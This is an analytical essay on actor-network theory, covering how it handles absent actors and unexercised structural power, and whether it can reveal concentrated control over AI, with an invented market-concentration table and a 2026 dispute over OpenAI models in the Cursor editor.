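The method, at least in its literal form, is therefore at fault when it leaves out people whom nobody consulted. Researchers who follow the actors will miss an effect when the people causing it aren't thinking about it and the people affected don't know where it comes from. Once the harm is visible, researchers can still find the effect by starting with the harm and working back. A comparison like Crenson's between Gary and East Chicago may also reveal it. Neither procedure is a way of following the actors, though an ANT researcher is free to use both.

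### A theory with no outside

Star and Law mostly wanted ANT researchers to take more people into account. In 1994 Nick Lee and Steve Brown made nearly the opposite objection. In *Otherness and the Actor Network* they argued that ANT is too ready to include anything at all. Callon and Latour had extended the status of actor to scallops and door closers, much as liberal democracies extended the vote to one excluded group after another. They had also described all these actors in the same terms, as gaining strength by gathering allies. When a vocabulary applies to everything, nothing can count as outside it. Anything outside a network appears only as something that has not joined yet, or that someone tried and failed to enrol, much as the continent in the article's subtitle, "The Undiscovered Continent", is undiscovered only from the explorers' point of view.

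ANT's founders had invited the charge by making such broad claims for the theory. In a note that Schultz (1998) posted to an internet mailing list, Latour says the theory aims to account for "the very essence of societies and natures". He wants to rebuild social theory out of networks rather than add networks to it.

More cases cannot answer this objection, because each one extends the vocabulary further. A study of the woman scraping off her onions would describe her in the same terms. Star seems to have seen part of this problem herself. She recommended that researchers sometimes refuse to translate people and accept what stays "wild to us". She imagined a McDonald's that catered for every diet, with kosher kitchens, organic farms and free lunches for the poor. She then imagined a passer-by who had joined a league to protect small family businesses that morning and did not go in. The company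 would presumably regard her as a customer it had yet to win. An ANT account could easily describe her in much the same way, which would miss what she thought she was doing.

Still, Lee and Brown's argument is more limited than it first appears. Any general vocabulary can describe people in terms they would reject, and a Marxist or an economist would redescribe the woman on the pavement just as readily. Describing her doesn't give anyone control over her. For many absent people, such as the Californian farmworkers who lost their jobs to the tomato harvester, being left out is a much greater harm than being described in sociologists' terms.

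But some people have good reasons to stay out of view. Bowker and Star observe that being visible to a system always brings disadvantages as well as advantages, and the man in San Diego would probably have gained nothing from officials learning what became of his prescription. Lee and Brown are right at least that bringing someone into the account does not always benefit them, and that ANT has no ready vocabulary for a person who wants neither to join a network nor to fight it.

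### Plasma

Latour offered something like a reply to Lee and Brown in *Reassembling the Social*, though he did not present it as one. He pointed out that a net consists mostly of holes. If what sociologists call society travels only along narrow channels, most of the world must lie between them. He called this background plasma, meaning everything that nobody has yet measured, formatted or connected. He asked readers to picture a map of London on which the known social world takes up no more room than the underground railway, and plasma is the rest of the city, including its buildings, inhabitants, weather, plants and cats. He described plasma as "not hidden, simply unknown", and thought it helped to explain why an army can disappear in a week and why the Soviet Union vanished within months.

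Plasma does give ANT an outside, far larger than the territory its researchers have covered, which partly answers the complaint that they claim to have covered everything. It is much less useful for finding absent actors, because it has no internal divisions. The laboratory's janitor, the cats, a woman with an infection she doesn't suspect and a child not yet born would all belong to it.

Latour uses "plasma" for the vast background that any action draws on, which he calls unknown and not yet connected. What counts as unknown depends on who is asking. The janitor knows that he cleans the laboratory, and Star knew she was allergic to onions. These facts were unknown only to the people who wrote the accounts. "Not yet connected" also suggests that nobody has got round to making the connection, whereas people in Gary left air pollution alone because they expected U.S. Steel to object. Latour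 didn't propose plasma as a theory of exclusion, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed one, but it can't explain why people or issues are left out.

### An appeal for admission

Latour had dealt with exclusion more directly in *Politics of Nature*, which came out in English in 2004. He treats both people and things as candidates for membership of a "collective", and he wants the collective to decide openly which to admit. According to the summary reproduced in *Notes from Bruno Latour Politics and Nature*, he replaces the old separation between facts and values with the power to take into account, which settles how many candidates there are, and the power to rank them.

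Each power involves two tasks. Under the first, the members face something they cannot explain away, which Latour calls perplexity, and consult whoever is competent to judge it. Under the second, they rank the newcomer against the existing members and then institute the result, which closes the question for the time being. The collective excludes candidates that lose, but it has to acknowledge that it has excluded them, and they may appeal in a later round.

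Latour's example is the about eight thousand people a year who were then dying on French roads. The French had in effect ranked fast driving above those lives, without ever quite deciding to. His procedure would make them acknowledge this and would allow the question to be raised again. This improves on the scallop study, where people who wanted a different problem addressed do not appear in the account. It also bears on Bachrach and Baratz's complaint about buried issues. People who must acknowledge what they have excluded cannot easily pretend that it never came up, although they can acknowledge only what they have considered.

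Someone also has to bring the appeal. Latour (2018), in *Outline of a Parliament of Things*, describes an assembly of "all the spokespersons", whatever kind of being each speaks for. Road victims have relatives, doctors and statisticians to speak for them. Ahern (2020) uses *Politics of Nature* to think about political institutions for nonhumans such as dying species, fragile soils and a warming climate. Scientists already speak for all of these.

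A person or thing with no spokesperson is a harder case. In her article on residual categories, Star imagines an isolated adolescent with Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer, in 1979, before anyone had identified AIDS. He knows of no other patients. If his doctor also fails to recognise what is unusual about his illness, nobody will appeal on his behalf, and he can't appeal himself because he doesn't know there is anything to appeal about. Star contrasts him with someone who shares a condition with twenty million others and can at least hope for a social movement.

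Latour partly answers this by giving scientists the job of detecting new candidates for the collective with their instruments, and moralists the job of going back to ask who is still outside. A being can therefore get in without a spokesperson at first, provided that it leaves some trace and somebody is looking. AIDS was noticed in roughly this way, when a cancer associated with elderly men began to appear in young men. Dobson (2008), in *Nature (and Politics)*, takes a similar lesson from Latour, that listening may matter as much in politics as speaking.

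This relies heavily on whoever owns the instruments. Latour disliked that too. *Politics of Nature* was meant to reduce the authority of scientists, and *Friends or Foes of Nonhumans* notes that he objected to treating them as the only authorised intermediaries between nature and politicians. But when a being has no voice and leaves only faint traces, the collective will depend on experts more than usual.

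Being included can also change an actor. Law's *Traduction/Trahison* starts from ANT's own principle that all representation betrays what it represents. Star's 1991 essay gives the example of Jan, a student of hers who was considering transsexual surgery and had come to value being neither a man nor a woman. As proof of seriousness, the clinic required its patients to live as women for two years, in conventionally feminine clothes. Jan got the surgery and became active in local women's business groups. Star was glad of the friendship but haunted by the procedure, which had no place for the person Jan had been when they met.

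People who do not yet exist fail Latour's test altogether, because they have no symptoms for a doctor to overlook and leave no traces for an instrument to pick up. Someone can volunteer to speak for them, as many people do in disputes about AI risk, but they cannot contradict their spokesperson, whereas the scallops of St Brieuc Bay could do so by failing to attach themselves. Future people will be able to object only once they are alive, when it may be too late to reverse the decision, and they will never be able to object if the decision prevents them from living.

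Choosing different cases will not correct this fault, because it lies in the method. An ANT researcher can study the forecasts, plans and organisations that living people create in the name of future people, and can show who gains influence by creating them. That would be worth knowing, but it would be a study of the spokespersons. ANT shares this limit with every approach that works only from traces. To say anything about the future people themselves, a researcher would need a view about what might happen to them, drawn from something other than the ties that exist now.

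## Can a theory that treats power as an outcome explain structural power?

A researcher can usually find a living worker and trace her ties to her employer. The researcher may still miss much of the employer's power over her, because it consists of things the employer could do but never has. Earlier sociologists used the word "power" for such cases. ANT's founders thought the word explained nothing, and they developed a replacement between 1981 and 1991.

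### How a large actor grows

Callon and Latour began their 1981 essay with Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Hobbes's sovereign is a man like any other until the multitude agrees to let him speak for it. Callon and Latour thought every large actor, such as a state or a multinational company, grows the same way, by coming to speak for many others.

They then asked why people can build such actors and baboons can't. Baboons also have ranks and alliances, but must keep renewing them because they have little except their own bodies to maintain them with. People can also rely on lasting things such as walls, contracts, uniforms and account books. On this view, a large actor is a small one sitting on a pile of black boxes. A finance minister can raise a tax with one sentence because employers already deduct it, banks already transfer it and courts already punish people who don't pay.

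The boxes can reopen. One of the essay's examples is an electric vehicle that Callon had studied in the 1970s, and Mladenović and Prodanović (2026) retell the story in *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power*. In 1973 the French electricity company EDF proposed the vehicle, along with a future in which such cars would replace petrol ones. It assigned the bodywork to the car manufacturer Renault, which went along at first, then withdrew and opposed the plan. The plan produced only a commercial vehicle running on lead-acid batteries. EDF had seemed able to dictate Renault's future only while Renault treated EDF's assumptions as settled.

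### Power held and power used

In *The power of associations*, Latour (1986) turned this into an argument against the concept of power itself. He argued that having power doesn't make anything happen, because other people have to carry out the action. His example was Amin Gemayel, then president of Lebanon, who officially had power over the country but whose orders very few people carried out. If they had obeyed him, calling him powerful would only have restated that fact. Latour called power "a stop gap solution to cover our ignorance" (quoted in Mills (2018), *What has become of critique?*).

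Latour contrasted two accounts of how an order travels. In the older one, the order gets its force from the person who issues it, and the sociologist has to explain only why it sometimes meets resistance. In Latour's, the order moves because each person takes it up for their own reasons, usually changing it a little, so the sociologist has to explain obedience at every step. He extended the point to society as a whole: "Society is not what holds us together, it is what is held together," a line that *Vers une géographie des associations hétérogènes* (Tollis, 2012) uses as an epigraph.

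If obedience depends on so many people, it is hard to see why it lasts. Latour offered an answer in 1991 in *Technology Is Society Made Durable*. He described a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their keys at the desk when they go out. Some do so when he asks, and a few more do when he puts up a notice. Then he attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and most guests hand it in to be rid of the lump in their pocket, whether or not they care what the manager wants. Latour concluded that sociologists who study only relations among people will never understand how domination lasts, because objects do much to sustain it.

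This is a theory of lasting power, and critics overlook it when they accuse ANT's founders of seeing power only while someone is exerting it. The weight on a hotel key still prompts guests to return it while the manager is asleep. But the weight burdens every guest who carries a key, whereas some kinds of power burden nobody until someone steps out of line.

### The manager who never threatens anyone

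Suppose the same hotel employs a cleaner who works an unpaid half-hour every evening and would like to complain, but doesn't. The manager has never dismissed anyone or hinted that he might. However, her contract lets him dismiss her with a month's notice, her room comes with the job, and no other hotel in town is hiring. A researcher who followed the manager for a year would describe a mild man doing routine tasks such as ordering towels, which would not explain why the cleaner stays silent.

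The political theorist Steven Lukes would say that this man has power over the cleaner all the same. Lukes holds that power is a capacity, and he calls it the "exercise fallacy" to equate power with the use of that capacity. A glass, for example, is fragile even if it never breaks. Lukes took the term from earlier work by Anthony Kenny and Peter Morriss. In the 2005 edition of *Power: A Radical View*, he admitted that he had committed the fallacy in the first edition, which defined power by what one person does to another.

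Latour's 1986 argument seems clearly to overlook structural power. He could reply that the cleaner's silence is something she does, so the manager's power consists of other people's actions, as his theory predicts. That is true, and it explains why the manager might lose that power if the whole staff complained together. But she keeps quiet because of what the manager could do to her, and an account that leaves this out makes her look merely timid.

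A second cleaner is a harder case for Latour. She likes the hotel, doesn't mind the extra half-hour and has never thought of complaining. The manager's ability to dismiss her doesn't affect her behaviour, so there isn't even a withheld complaint to study. If her contract and housing are the same as her colleague's, Lukes would say that the manager has the same power over both women, which the second would discover if she changed her mind.

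Lukes also warns against the "vehicle fallacy", which equates power with the resources a person would use to exercise it. The United States had far more weapons than North Vietnam and still lost the war. The warning applies to any ANT researcher who measures power by counting an actor's allies and black boxes. For example, the manager's right to give notice gives him little power if a court would order him to take the cleaner back.

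### Do organisations have powers of their own?

Critical realists, who follow the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, allow for capacities that nobody is using. Bhaskar distinguished between what people observe, everything that happens, and the mechanisms that can produce events even when they are not doing so. Elder-Vass (2008), in *Searching for realism, structure, and agency in Actor Network Theory*, illustrates such mechanisms with a laboratory that engineers a rat able to leap over buildings. The scientists would have made the rat, but it was already true before they tried that a rat built this way could leap over buildings.

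Elder-Vass combines this with the claim that a whole can have powers its parts would lack if they were not organised into it. A living cell can do things that its molecules could not do separately, and an organisation has powers that its members would lack without their roles in it. His main example comes from Latour's book on Aramis, an automated transport system planned for Paris and later abandoned. Latour had written that the "context" around the project came down to a handful of people who spoke in the name of money, official bodies or voters. Elder-Vass objects that those people could commit public money only because of the positions they held, so without the organisation there would have been no funds and no project.

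An ANT researcher can accept most of this. An official's authority to spend depends on a statute, a budget, a signature and a bank that honours it, all of which leave traces. Elder-Vass accuses Latour of reducing organisations to a few individuals, but acknowledges in a note that he has set nonhuman actors aside in that part of his argument. Adding the documents and accounts back restores much of the organisation. He also counts ANT's refusal to theorise stability among its gravest weaknesses, but cites neither the 1981 essay nor the 1991 paper, which are mainly about stability.

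Elder-Vass's own view of wholes brings him closer to ANT than his conclusion suggests. He thinks that researchers can explain a structure's powers by its parts and the relations among them, but that the structure still belongs in the explanation. Realists therefore need to trace ties as ANT researchers do, and Elder-Vass concedes that they have done too little of this. He and Latour still disagree about unused power. If the ministry funds nothing for a year, Elder-Vass can say that it still has the power to fund a project, but by Latour's 1986 argument, unused power is not power.

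Mills makes a similar case for studying "the centres of contemporary social power". He agrees with Latour that calling an institution powerful doesn't explain how it gets its way, and that sociologists should treat the word as the start of an investigation. But he insists that Apple, the Vatican and the European Central Bank are real things with distinct properties, even though nobody can mark their physical boundaries. He thinks ANT could accommodate this much, at least in theory.

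Latour advised anyone who hears of a "system" or an "organization" to ask which building it is in and which corridor leads to it. This is good advice for studying a central bank, since it leads the researcher to the room where a committee sets interest rates. It is less helpful when the important fact is something the bank hasn't done. In 2012 the European Central Bank announced that it was prepared to buy the bonds of struggling euro-zone governments under certain conditions. Borrowing costs in Italy and Spain fell sharply, yet the bank never bought any bonds under that programme. The announcement was an act that an ANT researcher could trace from Frankfurt to the traders' screens, but the traders responded to it because of what they thought the bank would do if they kept selling.

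### When "structure" names what needs explaining

Mills also defends broader terms such as capitalism and patriarchy, which, unlike companies and banks, have no physical location. A researcher may find that women in some country earn less than men, suffer more sexual violence and have fewer inheritance rights. Mills thinks the researcher can call these arrangements patriarchy without claiming to have discovered an entity behind them.

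Latour partly agreed. In *Reassembling the Social* he accepted such words as shorthand and said that throwing them all out would be "silly as well as pedantic", but he denied that the shorthand explains anything. Mills's own definition supports him here. If patriarchy is the name for a set of arrangements that put women at a disadvantage, it cannot also be the reason those arrangements exist. A law that passes land to sons does explain why daughters own less of it, and a researcher can trace the law through registries and courts.

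Mills's argument about statistics is stronger. Nobody would find a gap in pay across thousands of firms by following one manager around, because the gap is not a tie between any two people. Finding the gap shows that there is something to explain, as Crenson's comparison of two steel towns did, but it doesn't provide the explanation.

Mladenović and Prodanović raise the related problem of irreversibility. They think ANT researchers have said too little about why some networks are much harder to undo than others. Their example is capitalism, which they describe as an exceptionally strong network in which banks, laws, digital technology and multinational companies are so closely connected that the whole is extremely hard to change.

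On its own, this explanation comes close to being circular, because it attributes the network's resistance to change to its strength, and the evidence of that strength is the resistance. Callon and Latour would ask which box somebody would have to open, and what they would lose by opening it. A government that refused to pay its foreign debts, for instance, would need another lender, but other lenders would know about the default and might charge more or refuse to lend. With enough such details, a researcher could explain why the arrangement lasts without appealing to a further force called capitalism. But the details would include many claims about what would happen to people who tried to leave.

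Mladenović and Prodanović propose using ANT to map unusually fluid situations, in which the outcome is still open, and other theories to explain how the results affect the lasting social order. This is sensible, but a researcher would have to know beforehand which situations are fluid, and finding that out is a large part of the research. Mills makes the same objection to Latour's concession that ordinary sociology works well enough for whatever is already assembled.

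### Persuasion, threats and good connections

In *Is Actor Network Theory Critique?*, Whittle and Spicer (2008), who are not realists, criticise only the way researchers in organisation studies have used ANT. They think a critical theory should help researchers show that existing arrangements are not inevitable, question their own claims to knowledge, and look beyond efficiency to other ways of organising. They conclude that ANT is good for detailed description but poorly suited to these tasks.

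Some of Whittle and Spicer's criticisms conflict with Elder-Vass's. They object that Callon blamed the failure of EDF's vehicle partly on a catalyst in its fuel cells, as though the catalyst had properties of its own, whereas Elder-Vass complains that ANT researchers don't take the properties of things seriously enough. Whittle and Spicer also find that ANT studies make finished networks look inescapable, while Elder-Vass finds that ANT makes society look too fluid. Different studies may deserve different complaints, but no revision of the theory could satisfy both sides. Elder-Vass has the better argument about the catalyst, since reinterpreting a fuel cell that has stopped producing current won't make it work again.

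Whittle and Spicer's charge about inequality is stronger. They argue that the ability to translate other people's interests is unevenly distributed, and that a theory that places everyone on one level ignores this. Latour did have an account of this inequality. Latour (1999) described the large-scale side of a network as many interactions summed up, through forms and other devices, in one very small place. He later added that no place is bigger than any other, though some have "far safer connections with many more places than others." On this account, a company's headquarters is a few rooms with reliable lines to branches, banks and lawyers.

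That explains how the people in those rooms can do more than others, but not why the same sorts of people keep ending up there. Mladenović, in *Beyond the Network* (2025), identifies this gap as a lasting weakness. He suggests that ANT researchers disperse power "so widely that it no longer makes sense" rather than ignore it. He also reports Callon and Law's reply that nothing in ANT rules out studying inequality, provided that researchers trace how particular asymmetries arise and persist. The reply is fair, since parents pass on land, schooling and introductions, and each of these leaves a record. But the research would have to cover generations, whereas Callon's account of the scallops covers about twelve years.

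Mladenović prefers the term "assemblages", from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, to "networks" because it allows for arrangements that become lasting hierarchies. But changing the term doesn't explain how they become lasting, and Latour's example of the hotel key explains more about that.

Whittle and Spicer also complain that ANT researchers make no moral distinction between persuading or rewarding people and coercing, corrupting or intimidating them. In Callon's vocabulary, a fisherman who finds a graph convincing and a cleaner who complies only because she is afraid of losing her home would be equally enrolled. This is a weakness in the explanation as well as in the ethics. If the other side lost every means of hurting them, the fisherman would go on agreeing but the cleaner would stop complying. They may behave identically today, so a researcher can only tell them apart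 by making a claim about what they would do in other circumstances.

### What would happen if someone acted

This suggests a test of how far the two sides disagree. If a researcher can fully describe unexercised power by listing traceable ties and stating what would happen if someone acted, then ANT can include it without treating structure as a separate force. If that description leaves something out, the realists are right that explaining power takes more than this.

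In the hotel, the ties include the contract and the room that comes with the job. The researcher then adds that if the manager tried to dismiss the cleaner, he would succeed, and she would lose her income and her home. These claims describe his capacity. A further claim, that she would complain if she did not expect these losses, describes how that capacity affects her. The further claim is false of her contented colleague, but the claims about the manager's capacity still hold. They hold even though he is kind and will probably never dismiss anybody, because they concern what would happen if he tried.

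ANT researchers already make claims of this sort. When they call something an obligatory passage point, they mean that other actors could not bypass it and still reach their goals. When they call a network durable, they mean that it would withstand attempts to change it. Latour wrote that an automatic door discriminated against very small and very old people. This is true even on a day when only strong adults go through, because it describes what would happen to the others if they tried. Researchers can often find evidence for such claims, for example in dismissals at other hotels, court rulings, or what happened to the last person who complained.

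ANT researchers who made these claims openly would still have to give up some of what the founders said. The philosopher Graham Harman, an admirer of Latour, reads him as holding that an actor is only what it is doing now, with no unused potential. The claims about the hotel, however, concern things that are not happening. *A concept of power without potentia* (2013), a blog post sympathetic to Latour, accepts that he arguably had sound reasons for rejecting power but says that politics makes no sense without some concept of it. It proposes looking for one that fits the best of his thought. Claims about what would happen may require the smallest concession, because they base the manager's capacity on the contract, the law and the housing rather than on a hidden force inside him.

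The researcher would also have to judge whether the actors are right. Suppose a new law protects workers who complain about unpaid hours, but the cleaner hasn't heard of it. She would be just as quiet, but the manager would have only a reputation for a power he had lost. Someone who reported her beliefs without assessing them could not tell this case from the original one, and the difference would matter to anyone advising her. Telling them apart means taking a position on how the law works, which Callon's neutral observer may not do. It also means sometimes knowing more than the participants, and Mladenović and Prodanović say that one of ANT's basic commitments is to deny researchers that privilege. Crenson's study of Gary leaves a similar gap, since it shows what people expected of U.S. Steel but not what the company would have done.

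Missing ties would be the hardest thing to accept. The cleaner depends on this manager partly because nobody else has offered her a job. If every employer in town offered the same terms, she could not escape them by changing jobs, and no employer would have to threaten her. This is close to what sociologists usually mean by structural power, and a business could be in much the same position if all its possible AI suppliers imposed the same conditions. Tracing the cleaner's ties to her manager would not reveal this kind of power. A researcher would also need some idea of the jobs she might have had, which could come from a comparison with another town or from a theory of labour markets. The researcher would still have to find out how all those employers came to offer the same terms, and Callon and Latour's method remains a good way to do that.

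## Can an actor-network analysis detect concentrated control over AI?

A business that rents an AI system depends on its supplier roughly as the hotel cleaner depends on her manager. How much trouble the supplier could cause depends on which other suppliers would serve the business. An ANT researcher who wants to know who controls AI therefore has to record the suppliers a business could use as well as those it does use. Most published ANT studies of AI follow people who build or use particular systems, and those people may never have thought about which other suppliers they could use.

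### Twenty engineers and their music

In *Opening the Black Box of AI*, Erbay and Joyce (2025) studied how people build AI. They interviewed 20 software engineers in the north-eastern United States who design algorithms for composing music, and did fieldwork at AI music conferences and workshops. Fifteen of the engineers were academics and five worked in the private sector. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered the engineer's education, what they understood by words such as "algorithm" and "bias", and the steps they followed to build a system.

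The answers describe the ties clearly. Fifteen of the 20 engineers began a project by asking a generative AI system for code. All 20 used ChatGPT to fix errors, and none knew how it worked. They all trained their systems on datasets that other people had assembled, most often Lakh, which holds 176,581 MIDI music files. None knew who had made their dataset or whether musicians had taken part. All said their systems handled Western music best. One explained that microtonal music, which uses intervals smaller than those on a piano, is hard to label, and that somebody would have to put real labour into it.

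Erbay and Joyce conclude that engineers, ChatGPT and datasets together produce systems that recreate the values of capitalism and imperialism. To reach this conclusion, they explicitly add to ANT by placing the actors within larger social forces. They cite critics who say that ANT neglects power, and describe their aim as to "advance" the theory.

They argue that engineers prize efficiency, that efficiency is a founding value of capitalism (citing Marx), and that engineers therefore bring capitalism into the network. The interviews support the first claim well. They also offer some direct evidence of commercial pressure: one company owner said that AI tools were a must in a business where "you actually race against time", and others hoped to sell background music to shops and streaming services. But the second claim is theoretical, and the interviews can't show whether these engineers value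 efficiency for capitalist reasons, since engineers in a state laboratory or a charity also like code that runs quickly.

The argument about imperialism has a similar gap. The interviews trace how mostly Western data leads to mostly Western output, but to call this imperialism, Erbay and Joyce rely on earlier sociology of music, including Max Weber's account of how Western harmony became standardised. More tracing could have filled part of the gap. Synthesiser manufacturers agreed on the MIDI format in the early 1980s, and its note numbers ordinarily stand for the twelve notes of a piano's octave, so a Turkish melody needs a workaround to fit in the file. A researcher could trace the format back to those manufacturers and ask why they built for the customers they did. Colonial history might well be part of the answer, but dates and documents would then support the claim. A comparison with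 engineers in Istanbul would also help. Erbay and Joyce asked about unpaid musicians but interviewed only people who build these systems.

The study's evidence supports a stronger conclusion about concentrated control than the study draws. It says the popularity of Lakh, a free dataset, resembles a monopoly. But Lakh's publisher can't take the dataset back from an engineer who has already downloaded it, whereas OpenAI could close that engineer's ChatGPT account today. The study correctly treats the dataset and the chatbot as nonhuman actors that both shape the music, but it doesn't distinguish them by whether their owners could withdraw them.

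### What other researchers look for

Two other recent ANT studies of AI address questions that don't require the researcher to find out who could withdraw the systems, or on what terms. *A dancing bear, a colleague, or a sharpened toolbox?* (2026) used 76 survey responses and 15 interviews to examine how digital humanities scholars are taking up generative AI. Many valued it for saving effort and helping them learn new skills, while others worried about their identity as scholars. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) applies ANT to AI agents that interact with one another, and argues that a harmful result comes from the whole network, not only from what a programmer did or intended. This argument is useful to an investigator who is looking for one guilty programmer, but it would also help a company avoid questions about who connected the agents.

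Winkel (2025), in *Social Research on Generative AI between Actor-Network-Theory and Critique of Ideology*, describes ANT and the critique of ideology as two seemingly opposite ways to study generative AI. Winkel describes ANT as starting from interactions that a researcher can observe among users, companies and politicians. Erbay and Joyce tried to use both approaches at once, but the critique of ideology supplied conclusions that ANT had not established.

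Researchers outside ANT often begin with control. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the political economist Susan Strange's concept of structural power, the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others have to operate. The article locates this power over AI in finance, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms, as well as in the ownership of models. It warns that countries may adopt AI widely without controlling any of these. The article is a conceptual synthesis and doesn't test its claims against data, so it is best read as a list of places to look for concentrated control.

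The AI Now Institute, an American research institute critical of the large technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the companies that own cloud services, data and routes to customers stand to gain whichever AI products succeed, because other developers need what they own. ANT researchers could check this by finding out which cloud company a failed model developer had been paying.

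### From chips to applications

In the AI supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that the American company Nvidia designs for AI. Cloud companies and some model developers install these chips in data centres, where developers train and run their models. Application companies pay for access to the models and build products on them.

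Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, concentrates on the data centres. She begins with Winner's story about Moses's bridges, accepts that historians largely discount it, and argues that AI still has a politics because it centralises control. She reports that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity, and describes how Amazon turned an early lead and large amounts of capital into infrastructure that other companies now need. Her figure dates from January 2025 and covers all cloud computing, including payrolls and shopping sites. It is weak evidence of how much AI computing those two companies control, especially as some AI developers build their own data centres.

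Newcomers would need a lot of money. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put announced investment in data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars. They also report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or about $15 billion a year. SpaceX is also a rival, since it owns the Grok models.

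ANT researchers are well placed to find ties like this, which cut across markets. An economist who studied only the market for models would list Anthropic and SpaceX as competitors and might miss that one also supplies the other, which a researcher who followed the payments would find.

### Two markets that look alike on a map

Tracing payments, however, doesn't show how hard a supplier would be to replace. As an invented example, suppose four companies supply AI models, with market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and three supply chips, with shares of 85, 10 and 5%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. It approaches zero when a market has very many small sellers and reaches 10,000 when it has only one.

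| | Model suppliers (invented) | Chip suppliers (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Market shares (%) | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 85, 10, 5 |
| Squared shares | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 | 7,225 + 100 + 25 |
| Concentration index | 3,000 | 7,350 |
| Extra output needed from the others if the largest stopped selling | 67% | 567% |

As the last row shows, if the largest model supplier stopped selling, the other three would have to raise their output by two-thirds to serve everyone. That would be difficult, but it might be possible within a year or two. If the largest chip maker stopped selling, the two small ones would have to produce nearly seven times as much as before.

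Suppose an application company buys from the largest model supplier, which buys from the largest chip supplier. A map of ties shows this as three names joined by two identical lines. Adding all the other sellers hardly helps, because four names in one market and three in the other still look much alike. To show how the two dependencies differ, the researcher has to note beside each line who else could supply the customer, how long switching would take, and what the customer would lose in the meantime.

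ANT already has a term for a supplier with no substitute, Callon's "obligatory passage point". But the term is all-or-nothing, and most suppliers are neither irreplaceable nor easy to replace. Researchers could often find out how replaceable a supplier is by following the actors, as ANT studies normally do, because companies test rival chips, negotiate notice periods and write contingency plans, all of which leave documents.

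The index also has faults. Both invented markets would exceed 1,800, the threshold that American competition authorities set in 2023 for a "highly concentrated" market, although one is in a much worse position than the other. Published figures are often too coarse to calculate the index. If Neff's two companies are the largest in their market and have a joint share of 55%, the index could be anywhere from about 1,500 to about 3,000, depending on how they divide that share and how many others share the rest. A high market share is also only a resource. If new sellers could enter within a month, a company with 85% of the market would have little power over its customers.

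The map also shows dependencies that the index misses because it is calculated for one market at a time. Suppose all four model suppliers buy their chips from the same company. A customer unhappy with one supplier can move to another, and the index of 3,000 suggests a reasonable choice, but every option fails if the chip company stops deliveries. On the map, the lines from all four suppliers lead back to that company. To study control over AI, a researcher would need both the map and the notes on how replaceable each supplier is.

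### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute in 2026 made one of these dependencies public. Cursor is an AI-assisted code editor that became popular partly because programmers could choose among models from several companies. In February, SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and in June it agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) described the purpose as competing with coding tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Cursor would then belong to a rival of the companies whose models it offered.

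The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract, proposed a shutoff on 12 November, and said Cursor would get no future models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the agreement gave the company a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that he had acknowledged that xAI trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's.

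According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". This is how people talk about a black box. Cursor had been able to build on the models for nearly four years before OpenAI's view of Cursor's owner began to matter.

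An ANT researcher with access to the contract could have found this power in July. ANT researchers study texts, and a clause that lets one side cancel if the other changes hands is a text. The clause also describes an action that would become possible only if a particular event occurred. Anyone who ignored it until OpenAI invoked it would have committed the exercise fallacy.

The clause doesn't show how much damage OpenAI could have done. Truell put OpenAI's models at about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, which suggests that most users could have managed without them. But he had a reason to reassure customers, and nobody independent seems to have checked the figure. The share of traffic also doesn't show how many people depended on the models, since it would still be 5% if a quarter of Cursor's customers each used them for a fifth of their work.

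Some programmers could have replaced OpenAI's models more easily than others. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained that users could connect their own OpenAI account for chat and agent requests and pay OpenAI separately. That would not have restored autocomplete, background agents or several other features. Users could also install OpenAI's own coding extension or switch to another company's model. Someone who only asked OpenAI's models an occasional question might hardly have noticed the cutoff, but a team that had built its routine around the background agents would have had to rebuild it.

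Anthropic, another supplier in a similar position, kept supplying Cursor. One of its founders said it would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. IDC (2026), a market research company, considered Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computers a plausible reason. If IDC is right, this case shows why a list of competing suppliers can mislead. Anthropic looked like the obvious replacement for OpenAI, but it had its own reasons not to upset SpaceX, Cursor's owner.

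The proposed shutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access, and Clubic reports that it set no new deadline. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra, the advanced model OpenAI had earlier withheld. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on how customers use its models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

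OpenAI used its power to give notice and to withhold new models, but never to cut off the old ones. The unused threat may have won it the stronger protections, or OpenAI may have needed the customers, as TechCrunch suggested, and given way. The public record fits both explanations, and an ANT researcher would need the drafts of the agreement and interviews with the negotiators to choose between them. OpenAI said that developers would feel its decision most, but none of these reports mentions developers as a party to the notice or the deal.

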